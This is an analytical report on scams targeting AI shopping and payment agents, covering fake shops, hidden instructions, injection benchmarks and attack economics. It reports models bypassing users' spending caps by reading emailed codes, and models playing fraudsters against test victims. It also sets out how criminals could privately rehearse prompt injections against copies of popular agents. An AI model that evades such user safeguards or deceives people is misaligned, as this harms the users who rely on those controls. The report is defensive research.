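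A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text told AI systems to treat it as the real one. Zscaler asked the models which sites they could trust. None accepted the fake when they could compare it with the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake page was the only source. An agent that looks up a company's true address before paying would therefore probably avoid many such fakes.

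Zscaler writes of "measurable real-world impact", but neither company names a victim. The cryptocurrency wallet on the fake software page had received payments, but all were larger than the amount the page requested, so they may have come from earlier scams. Both companies use their reports to advertise products that block such pages, so they have a reason to make the threat look serious. But they also published the pages' addresses, so other researchers can check that the pages existed.

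Both reports also list the website that sold the running shoes. Zscaler links that site to the people behind the fake software licence, who had ten projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that led to similar pages. The five payment attempts in the two reports therefore probably come from at most four operators, some of whom may not have been serious criminals. The request for $5,000 looks more like a joke or an experiment than a plan, since few people would let an agent spend that much without asking them first.

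### Losses from cryptocurrency wallets

The clearest losses involve agents that control cryptocurrency. Somebody got Bankrbot, an agent that makes cryptocurrency transactions on request, to transfer about $150,000. Lobstar Wilde, another agent with a wallet, sent funds to a stranger, but reports described that transfer as an error, so it is weak evidence of fraud.

These cases are easier to find than thefts from shopping agents would be, because transfers on most cryptocurrency networks are public. The thefts are also easier to commit, because the agent can move the money itself, no bank checks the payment, and nobody can reverse it. The Bankrbot case shows that people will take money from an agent when the amount is large and the safeguards are weak, but not how soon they will target a shopping agent that has a $200 limit and pays by card.

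The Lobstar Wilde case shows that a mistake and a successful deception can look the same afterwards, a problem that will affect shopping agents too. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out that a user with a complaint may depend on records held by the agent's provider. They built a system that keeps tamper-evident records and checks them against rules, such as a list of approved merchants. It detected a violation in 63.6% of the test runs that contained one, and in 79.8% once agents recorded the user's permissions in a standard form. Most users have no such records, and even good records would leave some cases unexplained.

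### False shops that assistants recommend

There is much more evidence that AI assistants recommend fake shops. Podqi, a company that looks for counterfeits and copied brands, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's included sites that impersonated retailers, posed as defunct ones or sold knockoffs. Of those answers, 57% recommended the site, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. If each chatbot gave a third of the answers, about one answer in twenty recommended such a site.

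The story reached a wide audience just before Black Friday, when CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) warned that agents often can't tell copies of online stores from the originals. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026), which quotes an interview from CBS, cites a Podqi figure that more than 18% of answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid site. That is higher than the rate for any of the three chatbots in the other account, so it must measure something broader, perhaps including dead links. The lower figures are safer to use. The article also reports that Perplexity called us-stussy.com the official site of the clothing brand Stussy, whose real address is stussy.com.

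Podqi tested only chatbots' answers, and no agent bought anything. Some of the risky sites deliver the knockoffs they sell, which is a different problem from theft. Questions about a brand's regional websites were especially likely to produce a risky site, but shoppers may rarely ask them. Landymore's and Focal's accounts include no rate for ordinary search engines, so it is unclear whether asking a chatbot is more dangerous than searching.

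A few smaller tests suggest the same. In F-Secure's *Cozy Sweater, Cold Scam*, a researcher at the security company described a sweater from a scam advert to ChatGPT's shopping tool, which found the shop. But the researcher had also given part of the shop's name, which made the shop easy to find. In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked a model where to log in to 50 brands' services, and 34% of the 131 addresses it suggested were wrong (Doyle, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Pointing Users to Phishing Sites*). A wrong address that leads nowhere is harmless, but a criminal who learns which wrong addresses a model tends to give could register one.

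A similar danger is that an assistant gives a user a false support number, connecting them to a criminal who can ask for card details or a payment. Panda Security's *AI Search Scams* warns that fraudsters spread such numbers across the web and social media for AI systems to pick up. The method is plausible, since criminals placed false numbers in Google adverts in 2025, but nobody seems to have measured how often assistants repeat false numbers.

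The best evidence that people reach fake shops this way comes from Britain. National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, which uses data from the scam-checking service Ask Silver, reports that AI recommendations bring hundreds of visitors a day to copies of real businesses' websites. These copies take payment for products that never arrive. If they sold to the same share of visitors as illegal pharmacies did to visitors from poisoned search results, between one and nine of every 300 visitors would become victims. The comparison is rough, because the pharmacies' customers had often been looking for what the pharmacies sold.

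One of those who lost money was a journalist, whose June 2026 article for Tom's Guide, *I used ChatGPT to shop online*, describes paying a fake store while shopping with ChatGPT's help. One lesson the journalist drew was to be suspicious of a store that only an AI assistant seems to know about. Because the journalist made the payment, this was an ordinary purchase scam, although an AI system was involved. There seems to be no comparable public account of a shopping agent paying a fake store by itself.

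### What official figures leave out

Fraud statistics don't yet show how common agent-targeted scams are. The published British, French and American figures divide fraud by payment method and type of scam, and don't identify whether an AI agent chose the seller or made the payment. A bank might record a payment by a hijacked agent as unauthorised, because the user never wanted it, or as authorised, because the user had given the agent permission to pay. British figures for purchase scams cover bank transfers, so if an agent pays a fake shop by card, the loss may appear only as a dispute over missing goods.

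The latest British half-year figures are also too old, because they stop in June 2026, before Muse existed. The first full calendar year in which large numbers of consumers have agents that shop will be 2027, and UK Finance will publish its annual figures for that year in 2028 if it keeps to its present schedule.

Even then, the losses could be too small to stand out in official figures. Suppose that one in ten of Muse's first 10 million users bought something, and that criminals cheated one in a thousand of those buyers out of an average purchase of $200. There would be 1,000 victims and $200,000 in losses. British banks alone recorded 3.2 million cases of card-not-present fraud in 2025. Forecasters therefore can't treat the absence of agent-targeted scams from official figures as evidence that they are rare. For some time, they will have to rely on security companies, journalists and victims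 who happen to notice what went wrong.

### How far the market has developed

Criminals are still experimenting with hijacking agents to take payments, and this kind of fraud is not yet organised. A handful of operators have published pages that ask agents for money, and a test has shown that some models would pay, but outside cryptocurrency nobody has identified a victim. None of these reports describes tools for sale, whereas criminals can rent phone malware for a few hundred dollars a month. Most users of the 54 common templates are site owners, who seem to be copying each other rather than using a toolkit. The closest thing to a business is the group behind the fake software licence, which reused one scheme on many subjects.

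Fake shops are much more established. They already take money from people, and AI assistants now send them more visitors. When agents begin to pay without asking their users, these shops will automatically start taking money from agents too, even if the criminals running them never notice the difference.

This evidence justifies only a small change to the estimate for organised fraud. Pages containing payment requests for agents existed by March 2026, six months before Muse, so at least some criminals didn't wait for a mass market. That favours a date slightly before late 2029. The lack of known victims favours a later date, but only weakly, since a person who loses $3 through an agent may never find out. It seems reasonable to move the central estimate a few months earlier, to the middle of 2029. A much larger change would be justified if criminals were openly selling text that works on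 a popular shopping agent.

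## How often agents are cheated in tests

Tests can measure the share of traps that an agent falls for, which fraud statistics don't show. Because researchers set the traps, they know about every loss, including ones that a real user would overlook. But they can't tell from a test how often agents meet such traps in ordinary use, so a forecast needs other numbers too.

The meaning of a test result depends on who plays the attacker, what the agent can see and control, what counts as a loss, and whether the money is real. News coverage often leaves these details out.

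### Who plays the attacker

In *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten leading AI models bypassed their users' spending caps without being tricked. Each model had a cryptocurrency wallet, access to the user's email, and three invoices of one cent each. The cap allowed spending of one cent a day, and raising it required a one-time code that the wallet's provider, Circle, emailed to the user. The nine models took the code from the inbox and raised the cap in at least one of their 20 runs. PYMNTS reported the result in November 2026 under an inaccurate title, *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

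Two other experiments included an attacker. In one, the attacker sent an email urging the agent to raise the cap so that it could pay the invoices before a deadline. Seven models did so, fewer than without the email, because some recognised the email as an attack. In the other, the agent only had to summarise the inbox, but an attacker posing as the user had sent emails asking for two cents. Five of the ten models raised the cap and paid, which is the relevant figure for fraud. However, this figure doesn't show how often each model paid, and a model that makes the mistake once in 20 runs is much safer than one that always makes it.

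The result without an attacker still matters for fraud because a spending limit caps the loss only if the agent can't raise it. An emailed code is a poor safeguard against an agent that reads email. A fingerprint check on the user's own phone should be harder for an agent to get around. Circle now warns users in its documentation against the arrangement the researchers tested.

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social platform with 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters. The fraudsters could post, comment, send private messages and coordinate with each other. The main results measure how well each model cheats, not how easily it is cheated, because the researchers varied the model playing the fraudsters but used Qwen-2.5-32B for all the victims.

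| Model playing the fraudsters | Users cheated | Private conversations that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (without extended reasoning) | 17% | 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11% |

A smaller experiment instead varied the model playing the victims. With DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudster, 11% of users played by Qwen-2.5-32B lost money, compared with 4% of those played by the larger Qwen-2.5-72B and 1% of those played by DeepSeek-V3. Fraud also succeeded more often in longer conversations. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 11% of private conversations limited to five rounds and in 60% of those that could last 40. All these models are now old, so the trends are more useful than the exact rates.

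Newer models will also play the criminal. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) asked ten models to run a common marketplace scam, in which the seller offers a free item and keeps the delivery fee. Eight played the seller in almost every conversation, and when a model did, the buyer paid 73% of the time. The buyers were test personas, and real people may be warier. But if AI can do most of the talking, deceiving people takes less human work, which gives criminals a reason to keep targeting people instead of their agents.

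### Bad orders and bad bargains

An agent can lose money by obeying a planted instruction, such as one in a review to buy a gift card, or by accepting a bad bargain, such as paying $120 for a drill advertised at $89. An agent that obeys the planted instruction is no longer working for its user, while one that overpays is still working for its user but doing the job badly.

The two weaknesses need different remedies. A developer can train a model to follow a general rule never to obey instructions in the text of a web page. No similar rule works for bargains, because an agent has to take some account of what sellers tell it in order to shop. It has to check the price against other sellers' prices, the bill against the quote, and the request for payment against its own receipts.

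A small test in *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) suggests that a model can resist one kind of attack and fall for another. Claude Opus 5.5 and a weaker model, Claude Haiku, each used a cryptocurrency wallet to carry out ten tasks, six of which contained an attack. Opus ignored a false invoice and declined a request to hand over ownership, but both models proposed sending money to a fake service listed in the documentation. The researchers class this as an injection too, though it works much like a fake shop. A rule check outside the model blocked the payment. *APort Vault* (2026) tested this kind of defence on 4,371 real attempts.

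### Paying twice and paying too much

The most detailed test of bad bargains is in *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), which gave 12 models 80 tasks that involved buying financial data, such as share prices and company filings, for a client with a small budget. The agents paid with real cryptocurrency, but the sellers were simulated and shared one wallet, so no outsider gained or lost anything.

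Nine of the 12 models fell for at least one scam. Two simple tricks accounted for 79% of the 141 successful scams. Sellers who asked the agent to pay again for something it had already bought succeeded in 52 of 108 attempts. Sellers who quoted more than their own listed price succeeded in 60 of 343.

| Model | Traps that worked | Tasks with dishonest sellers passed (of 26) | Average cost per payment task |
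|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 26 | $1.15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 26 | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 25 | $0.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.8% | 25 | $1.43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.8% | 25 | $0.28 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.4% | 20 | $1.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.0% | 7 | $0.44 |
| GLM 5.3 | 11.8% | 12 | $0.31 |
| Beam 1.0 | 13.2% | 16 | $0.13 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18.3% | 12 | $0.31 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28.1% | 2 | $0.07 |
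| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.4% | 9 | $0.28 |

The cost includes running the model, which usually cost far more than the data did. Cheap models generally did worse, but GPT-6.1 Sol avoided every trap and cost slightly less than DeepSeek V4 Pro. So a provider that chooses its model well can get most of the protection without paying the highest price.

How safe a model looks depends on which tasks or traps are counted. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell for 8% of the traps it met and lost to a seller in 12.5% of all 80 tasks, but it failed 19 of the 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers. When sellers asked for a second payment, it paid all nine times, while Opus 5.5 refused all nine.

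An agent can also fail a task while losing little money. In one task, a seller asked both models to pay another $0.001 for a company filing. Sonnet paid, spent $0.013 in total and failed. Opus refused, bought the filing elsewhere for $0.010, spent $0.022 in total and passed. The client would have been $0.009 better off with the agent that failed. The benchmark rewards refusing a second charge, which is a good habit and would matter more if the charge were $200.

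The benchmark's estimate of waste, from $21.0 to $70.8 per $100 spent, is even less suitable as a fraud rate, because it includes poor answers to research questions and the cost of producing them. None of the $21.0 for Claude Fable 5.2 came from payment errors. Each model attempted each task only once. The researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the service they used to test the models.

### Sellers who are who they claim to be

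*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) describes twenty classes of fraud against agents that spend money. In six of them, the seller is who it claims to be, so an agent can check that it has reached the right shop and still pay too much. The seller might overcharge, charge a particular customer more, invent a fee, add charges step by step, trigger repeat payments, or deliver a cheaper version of what the agent bought.

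Srivastava and Paul's benchmark tests software that looks for fraud in an agent's payments, so its results don't show how easily agents fall for scams. They generated artificial traffic from records of real services and 1,068 real payments, then set their detectors to flag at most about 10% of honest activity. The detectors did no better than chance on eight of the twenty classes of fraud. They caught every case in which a seller provoked repeat payments, but only 3% of overcharging cases.

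The difference arises because honest sellers also often charge more than they quote. In the artificial traffic, 14.6% of honest purchases cost at least 15% more than the quote, while dishonest sellers charged 15% to 70% more. Raising the detection rate would have meant refusing about a fifth of honest payments. Chen and colleagues recommend that agents compare each quote with the listed price, which worked in their simulated market but would cause many false alarms where prices vary this much. Checking receipts for duplicates is more promising because it stops the trick that most often worked on agents.

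The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's records was $0.007, because these agents mostly bought small pieces of data or computing. A review that takes a dollar's worth of a person's time would cost 143 times the median payment. Even at ten cents per review, running the detectors would cost more than all the payments they protect. A seller could therefore cheat agents out of fractions of a cent for a long time before anyone found it worth investigating.

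That calculation doesn't apply to shopping agents. Reviews start to pay for themselves at a median payment of about $0.05, and the average purchase through Muse is more than $200, so a one-dollar review would add less than 0.5% to the cost. The payment records also come mostly from one agent, which made 81.6% of the payments. They are decent evidence about agents that pay for data per request, but weak evidence about anything else.

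### Do better models fix both?

Developers have made the most progress against planted instructions, known as prompt injection. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved more in resisting prompt injection than in any other area of agent safety. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have saturated commonly used tests, meaning they score too well for the tests to reveal much more.

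*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found that planted instructions succeeded in 19.6% of attempts on average. Newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 followed 26.3% of the instructions, GPT-5.4 followed 12.6%, and the small GPT-5 Nano followed 8.4%. Nano's low figure may partly reflect its limited ability, since a model that often fails at the user's task may also fail at the attacker's.

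The setting and the number of attempts can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, that figure was still 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have passed 78.6% within eight attempts. Some cases must therefore have been much harder to break than others, so treating attempts as independent would overstate the risk from repeated attacks.

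Success rates also depend on the attacker's skill. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), every tested model became easier to hijack as the attacking AI became more capable, and people in a public competition also found ways past leading models' defences. A forecaster may therefore learn little about next year's attacks from a falling success rate on a fixed set of attacks.

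*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how successive models handle bad bargains. Eighteen models each ran simulated online stores five times, for a year each time, and had to negotiate with suppliers for stock. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 were dishonest. Some inflated their prices or sold worthless memberships, while others sent defective goods or only 60% to 70% of an order. The table gives the share of each model's purchasing money that went to dishonest suppliers.

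| Model family, oldest to newest | Share paid to dishonest suppliers |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 15.0%, 0.1%, 5.4% |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.6%, 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash | 12.6%, 2.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus, 3.6-Plus, 3.7-Max, 3.8-Max-Preview | 20.1%, 10.7%, 9.9%, 6.1% |
| Kimi K2.6, K3 | 17.2%, 5.9% |

Four of these five families did better at the end than at the start, but results varied so much from year to year that the order within a family could easily change. GLM 5.2 paid dishonest suppliers 2.0% of its money at one reasoning setting and 19.7% at a higher one. The agents lost less than they paid these suppliers, because most of the suppliers delivered something of value.

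GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than any other model, turning ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million, even though only two models spent a larger share of their money with dishonest suppliers. An agent can make money for its owner while being cheated, and an owner who is pleased with the total has little reason to look for fraud.

The models recognised crude tricks, and paid for worthless memberships only three times in the test. They did much worse when the fraud became apparent only after delivery, and defective goods accounted for 53.4% of the money paid to dishonest suppliers. The models seldom learned from being cheated. Of 1,141 agreements with dishonest suppliers, 943 involved an item that the agent had agreed to buy from the same supplier more than once. For 17 of the 18 models, dishonest suppliers made up a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on.

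Some deception may work better on more capable agents. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested manipulative page designs, such as a pre-ticked box for an unwanted extra. These designs steered agents to the wrong outcome in over 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people, and worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned for longer. The test used models from late 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it on the agents consumers now use.

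Better models reduce both weaknesses, but unevenly. The best models of late 2026 almost never fall for a trap they can detect from a receipt or a price list, and they resist most planted instructions in familiar settings. There is much less evidence that they can recognise a dishonest seller whose price, page and paperwork all look normal. Criminals therefore have a growing reason to cheat agents with bad bargains rather than planted instructions.

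### From the test to the shop

Artificial sellers behave more simply than real ones. In E-Commerce Bench, about a quarter of suppliers cheat regardless of how well cheating works, whereas real criminals keep using only the tricks that succeed. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that sellers played by language models cheated almost always or almost never, depending on the goal the researchers gave them, while human sellers fell in between. A high fraud rate in such a market may mostly reflect one line of the seller's instructions.

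Attackers in tests often know more than a criminal would. Breckenridge and colleagues wrote their emails knowing that the agent had a wallet, how its cap worked and that it could read the inbox. A stranger would have to guess all this about a particular victim. But a criminal can subscribe to a popular shopping agent and practise on it at home, so this gap in knowledge is smaller for consumer products than for agents a company has built for itself.

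How often an agent is cheated also depends on whether it expects a trap. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* describes models that identify fake login pages almost perfectly when asked to, but still enter passwords on such pages while carrying out a task. Zscaler's test also asked models for a judgment, in this case about which sites they could trust. Forecasters should prefer tests that give the agent an ordinary task and no hint of fraud.

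Many of these experiments also leave out a bank's checks and refunds, since even the agents that spent real money used cryptocurrency. Srivastava and Paul expect that an ordinary checkout, which ties the final charge to an agreed order, would make it possible to check for two of the eight frauds they couldn't detect. But they expect reversible payments to encourage a different fraud, in which customers falsely claim that their agent bought something without permission.

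The tests differ most from real life in what the agents buy. In the two experiments with the clearest loss figures, agents bought financial data for fractions of a cent or stocked a simulated store. Neither experiment tested whether an agent could buy something like a cordless drill from ordinary websites when some of them were fake. A forecaster could start by assuming that traps an agent can catch by checking its own records succeed 0% to 1% of the time against the best models and 2% to 31% of the time against the others. No test yet provides a comparable figure for fake shops, which are probably the more common danger.

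## Calculating when attacking agents pays

Whether an agent that falls for 5% of traps is worth attacking depends on how much each success brings in and what the attack costs. Nobody has measured most of these quantities for shopping agents, but a simple calculation shows which ones matter most.

### The criminal's accounts

The profit from one attack, such as a planted review or a listing for a drill that doesn't exist, is:

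profit = N × p × v × c − F − k × N

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Agents the attack reaches before somebody blocks it | 20,000 |
| p | Chance that each of these agents complies | 1%, 8% or 50% |
| v | Amount taken from each victim | $40 |
| c | Share the criminal keeps after reversed payments and cash-out | 0.3 |
| F | Cost of finding an attack that works | $5,000 |
| k | Cost of reaching each agent | $0.02 |

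N × p is the number of victims. Multiplying it by v gives the money they lose, and multiplying that by c gives the part the criminal keeps. The criminal pays F once and pays k for every agent, including those that ignore the attack. Setting the profit to zero gives the lowest compliance rate at which the attack covers its costs:

break-even p = (F/N + k) / (v × c)

In the example, F comes to 25 cents per agent and k adds 2 cents, while each victim brings in $12. The attack therefore breaks even when 2.25% of agents comply ($0.27 divided by $12). The criminal loses $3,000 if 1% comply, makes $13,800 if 8% do, and makes $114,600 if half do. With these invented inputs, the attack would lose money against the best models tested, which fell for at most 1% of traps, and make money against many of the others.

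The formula simplifies one from Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Their formula adds up the expected gain from each user, multiplies the total by the chance that the bank or other service fails to stop the fraud, and subtracts the cost of the attack.

The compliance rate p covers every step up to the payment, so it falls if users have to approve the purchase. If 8% of agents choose the fake drill but only half of their users approve it, p is 4% and the profit drops from $13,800 to $4,200. N should include only agents that can pay or can get their users to pay.

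F has to include the cost of failed searches. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, stresses that a criminal's average gain has to exceed the average cost of all attacks, including unsuccessful ones. If only one search in four finds a working attack, each working attack costs $20,000 on average and the break-even rate rises to 8.5%.

The terms also affect each other. Taking $200 instead of $40 would multiply the income by five if nothing else changed, but more users would refuse to approve the purchase or dispute it later, which lowers p and c. An attack that takes more may also attract attention sooner, which lowers N.

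### Blocking the attack or the money

A provider can lower N by ending an attack sooner. If the listing reaches 1,000 agents a day, blocking it after two days instead of twenty cuts N from 20,000 to 2,000. Banks and card networks can lower c by reversing more payments or making it harder to cash out. The table compares the two approaches for an attack that costs $5,000 to find and for one bought ready-made for $100.

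| Change | Break-even p if F is $5,000 | Break-even p if F is $100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25% | 0.21% |
| Attack lasts half as long | 4.33% | 0.25% |
| Criminal keeps half as much | 4.50% | 0.42% |
| Attack lasts a tenth as long | 21.0% | 0.58% |
| Criminal keeps a tenth as much | 22.5% | 2.08% |

Lowering c and blocking the attack early work almost equally well when the attack is expensive to find. Lowering c has a slight advantage because the criminal still has to pay to reach all 20,000 agents. When the attack is cheap to find, lowering c works much better, because blocking the attack early hurts the criminal mainly by leaving fewer victims to cover F, which matters little if F is only $100.

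A criminal whose attack is blocked can also pay another F to release a new one, whereas a lower c reduces the income from every attack that cashes out the same way. Quick blocking therefore protects well while working attacks are scarce, but making stolen money harder to keep matters more once criminals can buy attacks cheaply. However, cutting N by a factor of ten may be far easier for a provider than cutting c by as much would be for banks.

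### Rehearsing on an identical copy

A criminal who attacks a popular shopping agent can practise in private, whereas a phone scammer has to test a story on people, some of whom will report the call. The criminal subscribes to the agent, builds a page, sends their own copy of the agent to it, and changes the wording until the agent pays. Because the victims' agents run the same model, an attack that works reliably in these tests has a good chance of working on them too. The criminal pays F once and releases only the version that worked.

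A low attack success rate is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose 0.5% of attempts in a test succeed. If attempts are independent, a criminal needs an average of 200 to succeed once, and about 600 for a 95% chance of at least one success. At $1 per attempt, which is within the range of per-task costs for leading models in the Agent Money Benchmark, 200 attempts cost $200.

The 0.5% is also not the share of users who will fall victim. That depends on how well the successful wording works when the criminal uses it again, and the same test result could arise in very different ways:

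- Every wording works 0.5% of the time, by luck. The criminal releases one, 100 of the 20,000 agents comply, and the attack loses $4,200.
- One wording in 200 works every time and the others never do. The criminal finds it and releases it, all 20,000 agents comply, and the attack makes $234,600.

The criminal can find out which case applies by trying the successful wording another 20 times. If it worked only by luck, there is about a 90% chance that all 20 attempts will fail. A forecaster who sees only the average success rate cannot tell the cases apart, so test results would be more useful if they also included how often the best wording works when repeated.

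Real attacks will fall somewhere between these extremes, because users give their agents different tasks, settings and stored information. Rehearsal can also fail because the provider may notice an account that keeps visiting the same strange page, or may update the agent before the criminal releases the attack. Where users approve purchases, the criminal can see what the approval screen shows but can't test how thousands of strangers will react to it.

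### Why most weak targets go unharmed

Most people who neglect their security never suffer for it. One survey found that 20% of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet far fewer than 20% lose their accounts each year. If criminals leave so many poorly protected people alone, they might leave poorly protected agents alone too.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks from targeted ones to explain why most people never experience most kinds of attack. The cost of a scalable attack, such as spam, hardly rises with the number of people attacked. A targeted attack takes effort for each person, so it pays only against people the criminal can identify as worth much more than average.

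Identifying good targets is hard when they are rare. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to succeed. Herley's 2014 paper shows that the criminal must find a visible sign about 500 times more common among people worth attacking than among everyone else.

Even an obvious weakness can be worthless to a criminal. In an example from *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as a password. A program can find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. If all three are independent, a criminal gets into one account for every million customers they investigate. Anyone else who tries the same method gets into the same account, so 100 criminals using it would have to share the money.

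Much of this protection disappears when the target is a popular AI agent. Everyone who uses the same model shares its weaknesses, and a criminal can discover them at home without investigating any of the users. Attacking more agents also adds little to the cost. In the worked example, doubling the number of agents from 20,000 to 40,000 raises the total cost by only 7%, from $5,400 to $5,800. The criminal doesn't have to know which visiting agents are vulnerable, because a failed attempt costs only two cents.

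Competition between criminals still protects agents somewhat, perhaps more than it protects people. Criminals who use the same wording will cheat the same agents, and an agent with a $200 limit can lose that money only once. If ten criminals split the money equally, each makes $1.20 per victim instead of $12, and the break-even rate rises to 22.5%. Attacks that reach many targets are also easy to notice, so they attract defenders as well as imitators.

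The argument also still applies to unusual agents. A company that builds its own purchasing agent may leave a serious weakness in it, but a criminal has little reason to spend $5,000 looking for a weakness that only one company has, unless that agent controls enough money.

### What spam earned

Criminals can make money from spam even when few recipients respond. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured the response rate by infiltrating the Storm botnet. Storm's hijacked computers received their instructions through intermediate machines, and the researchers ran eight of these. They changed the links in some of the spam they relayed, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. This let them count visits and attempted purchases without taking any card details.

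The experiment covered 469 million emails in three campaigns, one of which advertised an online pharmacy. Internet News' *Spam Not So Profitable?* reports the pharmacy results:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 376 |

Only one email in 12.4 million led to a sale, and the 28 orders were worth about $2,700. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate that spam senders charged just under $80 per million messages, so a pharmacy that hired one at that price would have paid almost $28,000 for the campaign. This advertising could be profitable only for someone who could send messages far more cheaply, such as the owner of a botnet. The researchers estimated that Storm's pharmacy spam brought in about $7,000 a day, but with only 28 sales in the sample, that figure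 could easily be wrong by a third through chance alone.

A forecaster should base the compliance rate for agents on the share of shop visitors who tried to buy, about 0.27%, rather than on the rate for all emails sent, one in 12.4 million. Nearly all the emails failed before anyone saw the shop, because a filter stopped them or nobody clicked. An agent looking for a cordless drill has already opened the page, and its user already wants to buy. At 0.27%, the worked example would show a loss of almost $4,800. The true rate for a convincing fake shop is probably higher, since a user who asks for a drill is more likely to buy than someone who clicked on an unsolicited advert for pills.

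The experiment is also a reason not to assume that an attack with a large reach makes large profits. Herley's 2014 paper cites estimates that a botnet responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million, and that all spammers together earned tens of millions of dollars a year. An attack that reaches millions of agents could also earn little relative to its reach if few of them can pay.

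### Getting the money out

A thief who gets into a bank account can't simply send the money to themselves, because the bank can trace and reverse the transfer. Many therefore use money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on, often believing they have a real job. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) follows a stolen $100. The mule receives it, keeps $10 and wires $90 abroad. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $100 back from the mule. The mule ends up losing the $90 that the thief gains.

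In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley argue that the number of mules, more than the number of stolen passwords, limits how much thieves can take. They cite researchers who found 8,310 bank passwords in ten days on a single botnet, a rate of about 300,000 a year. They also cite a journalist who had interviewed more than 150 mules and reported that most made only one transfer, worth slightly less than $10,000 to the thieves. Sellers offered stolen logins for at most about 5% of the money in the accounts, which would make no sense if the accounts were easy to empty. However, those were asking prices, and nobody had observed the sales.

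The paper also lists five thefts from businesses and other organisations, which suggest how low c can be. Thieves tried to take about $5 million in total, and banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of it. If the mules took a tenth of the rest, the thieves kept about 18% of what they tried to steal. The cases come from one journalist's reports, so they may not be typical.

The profit formula leaves out this limit because it assumes the criminal can cash out any amount at the same rate. In the worked example, 50% compliance would divert $400,000. If each receiving account can take $10,000 before a bank closes it, the criminal needs 40 accounts. With only seven, they can divert at most $70,000, and their profit falls from $114,600 to $15,600. That is barely more than the $13,800 they would make at 8% compliance, which also takes seven accounts. If cash-out capacity is scarce, agents could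 become much easier to fool without a matching rise in fraud.

Splitting a theft into small payments doesn't remove the risk of detection. Florêncio and Herley consider a thief stealing $10,000 through a thousand transfers of $10. Each transfer must have less than a 0.07% chance of detection for the thief to have an even chance of taking it all unnoticed. With $40 payments, the limit is about 0.28%. These limits assume that one detection ends the scheme. That is too strict for a shop, because banks expect even honest shops to receive some complaints, though a shop that never delivers anything will receive many.

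The difficulty of cashing out may not limit fraud against agents as tightly. Florêncio and Herley restricted their claims to the bank accounts of American consumers, whom banks must refund for unauthorised transfers, and they wrote before instant payments were common in the United States. Payments that the victim authorises are harder to recover. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati et al., 2026) cites a US Senate investigation which found that the three largest banks behind Zelle refunded victims of such scams only 12% of the time in 2023. A fake shop that takes cards needs no mules at first, though it needs a bank to process its payments, as the illegal pharmacies did. Most of the difficulty of cashing out disappears when agents pay in cryptocurrency.

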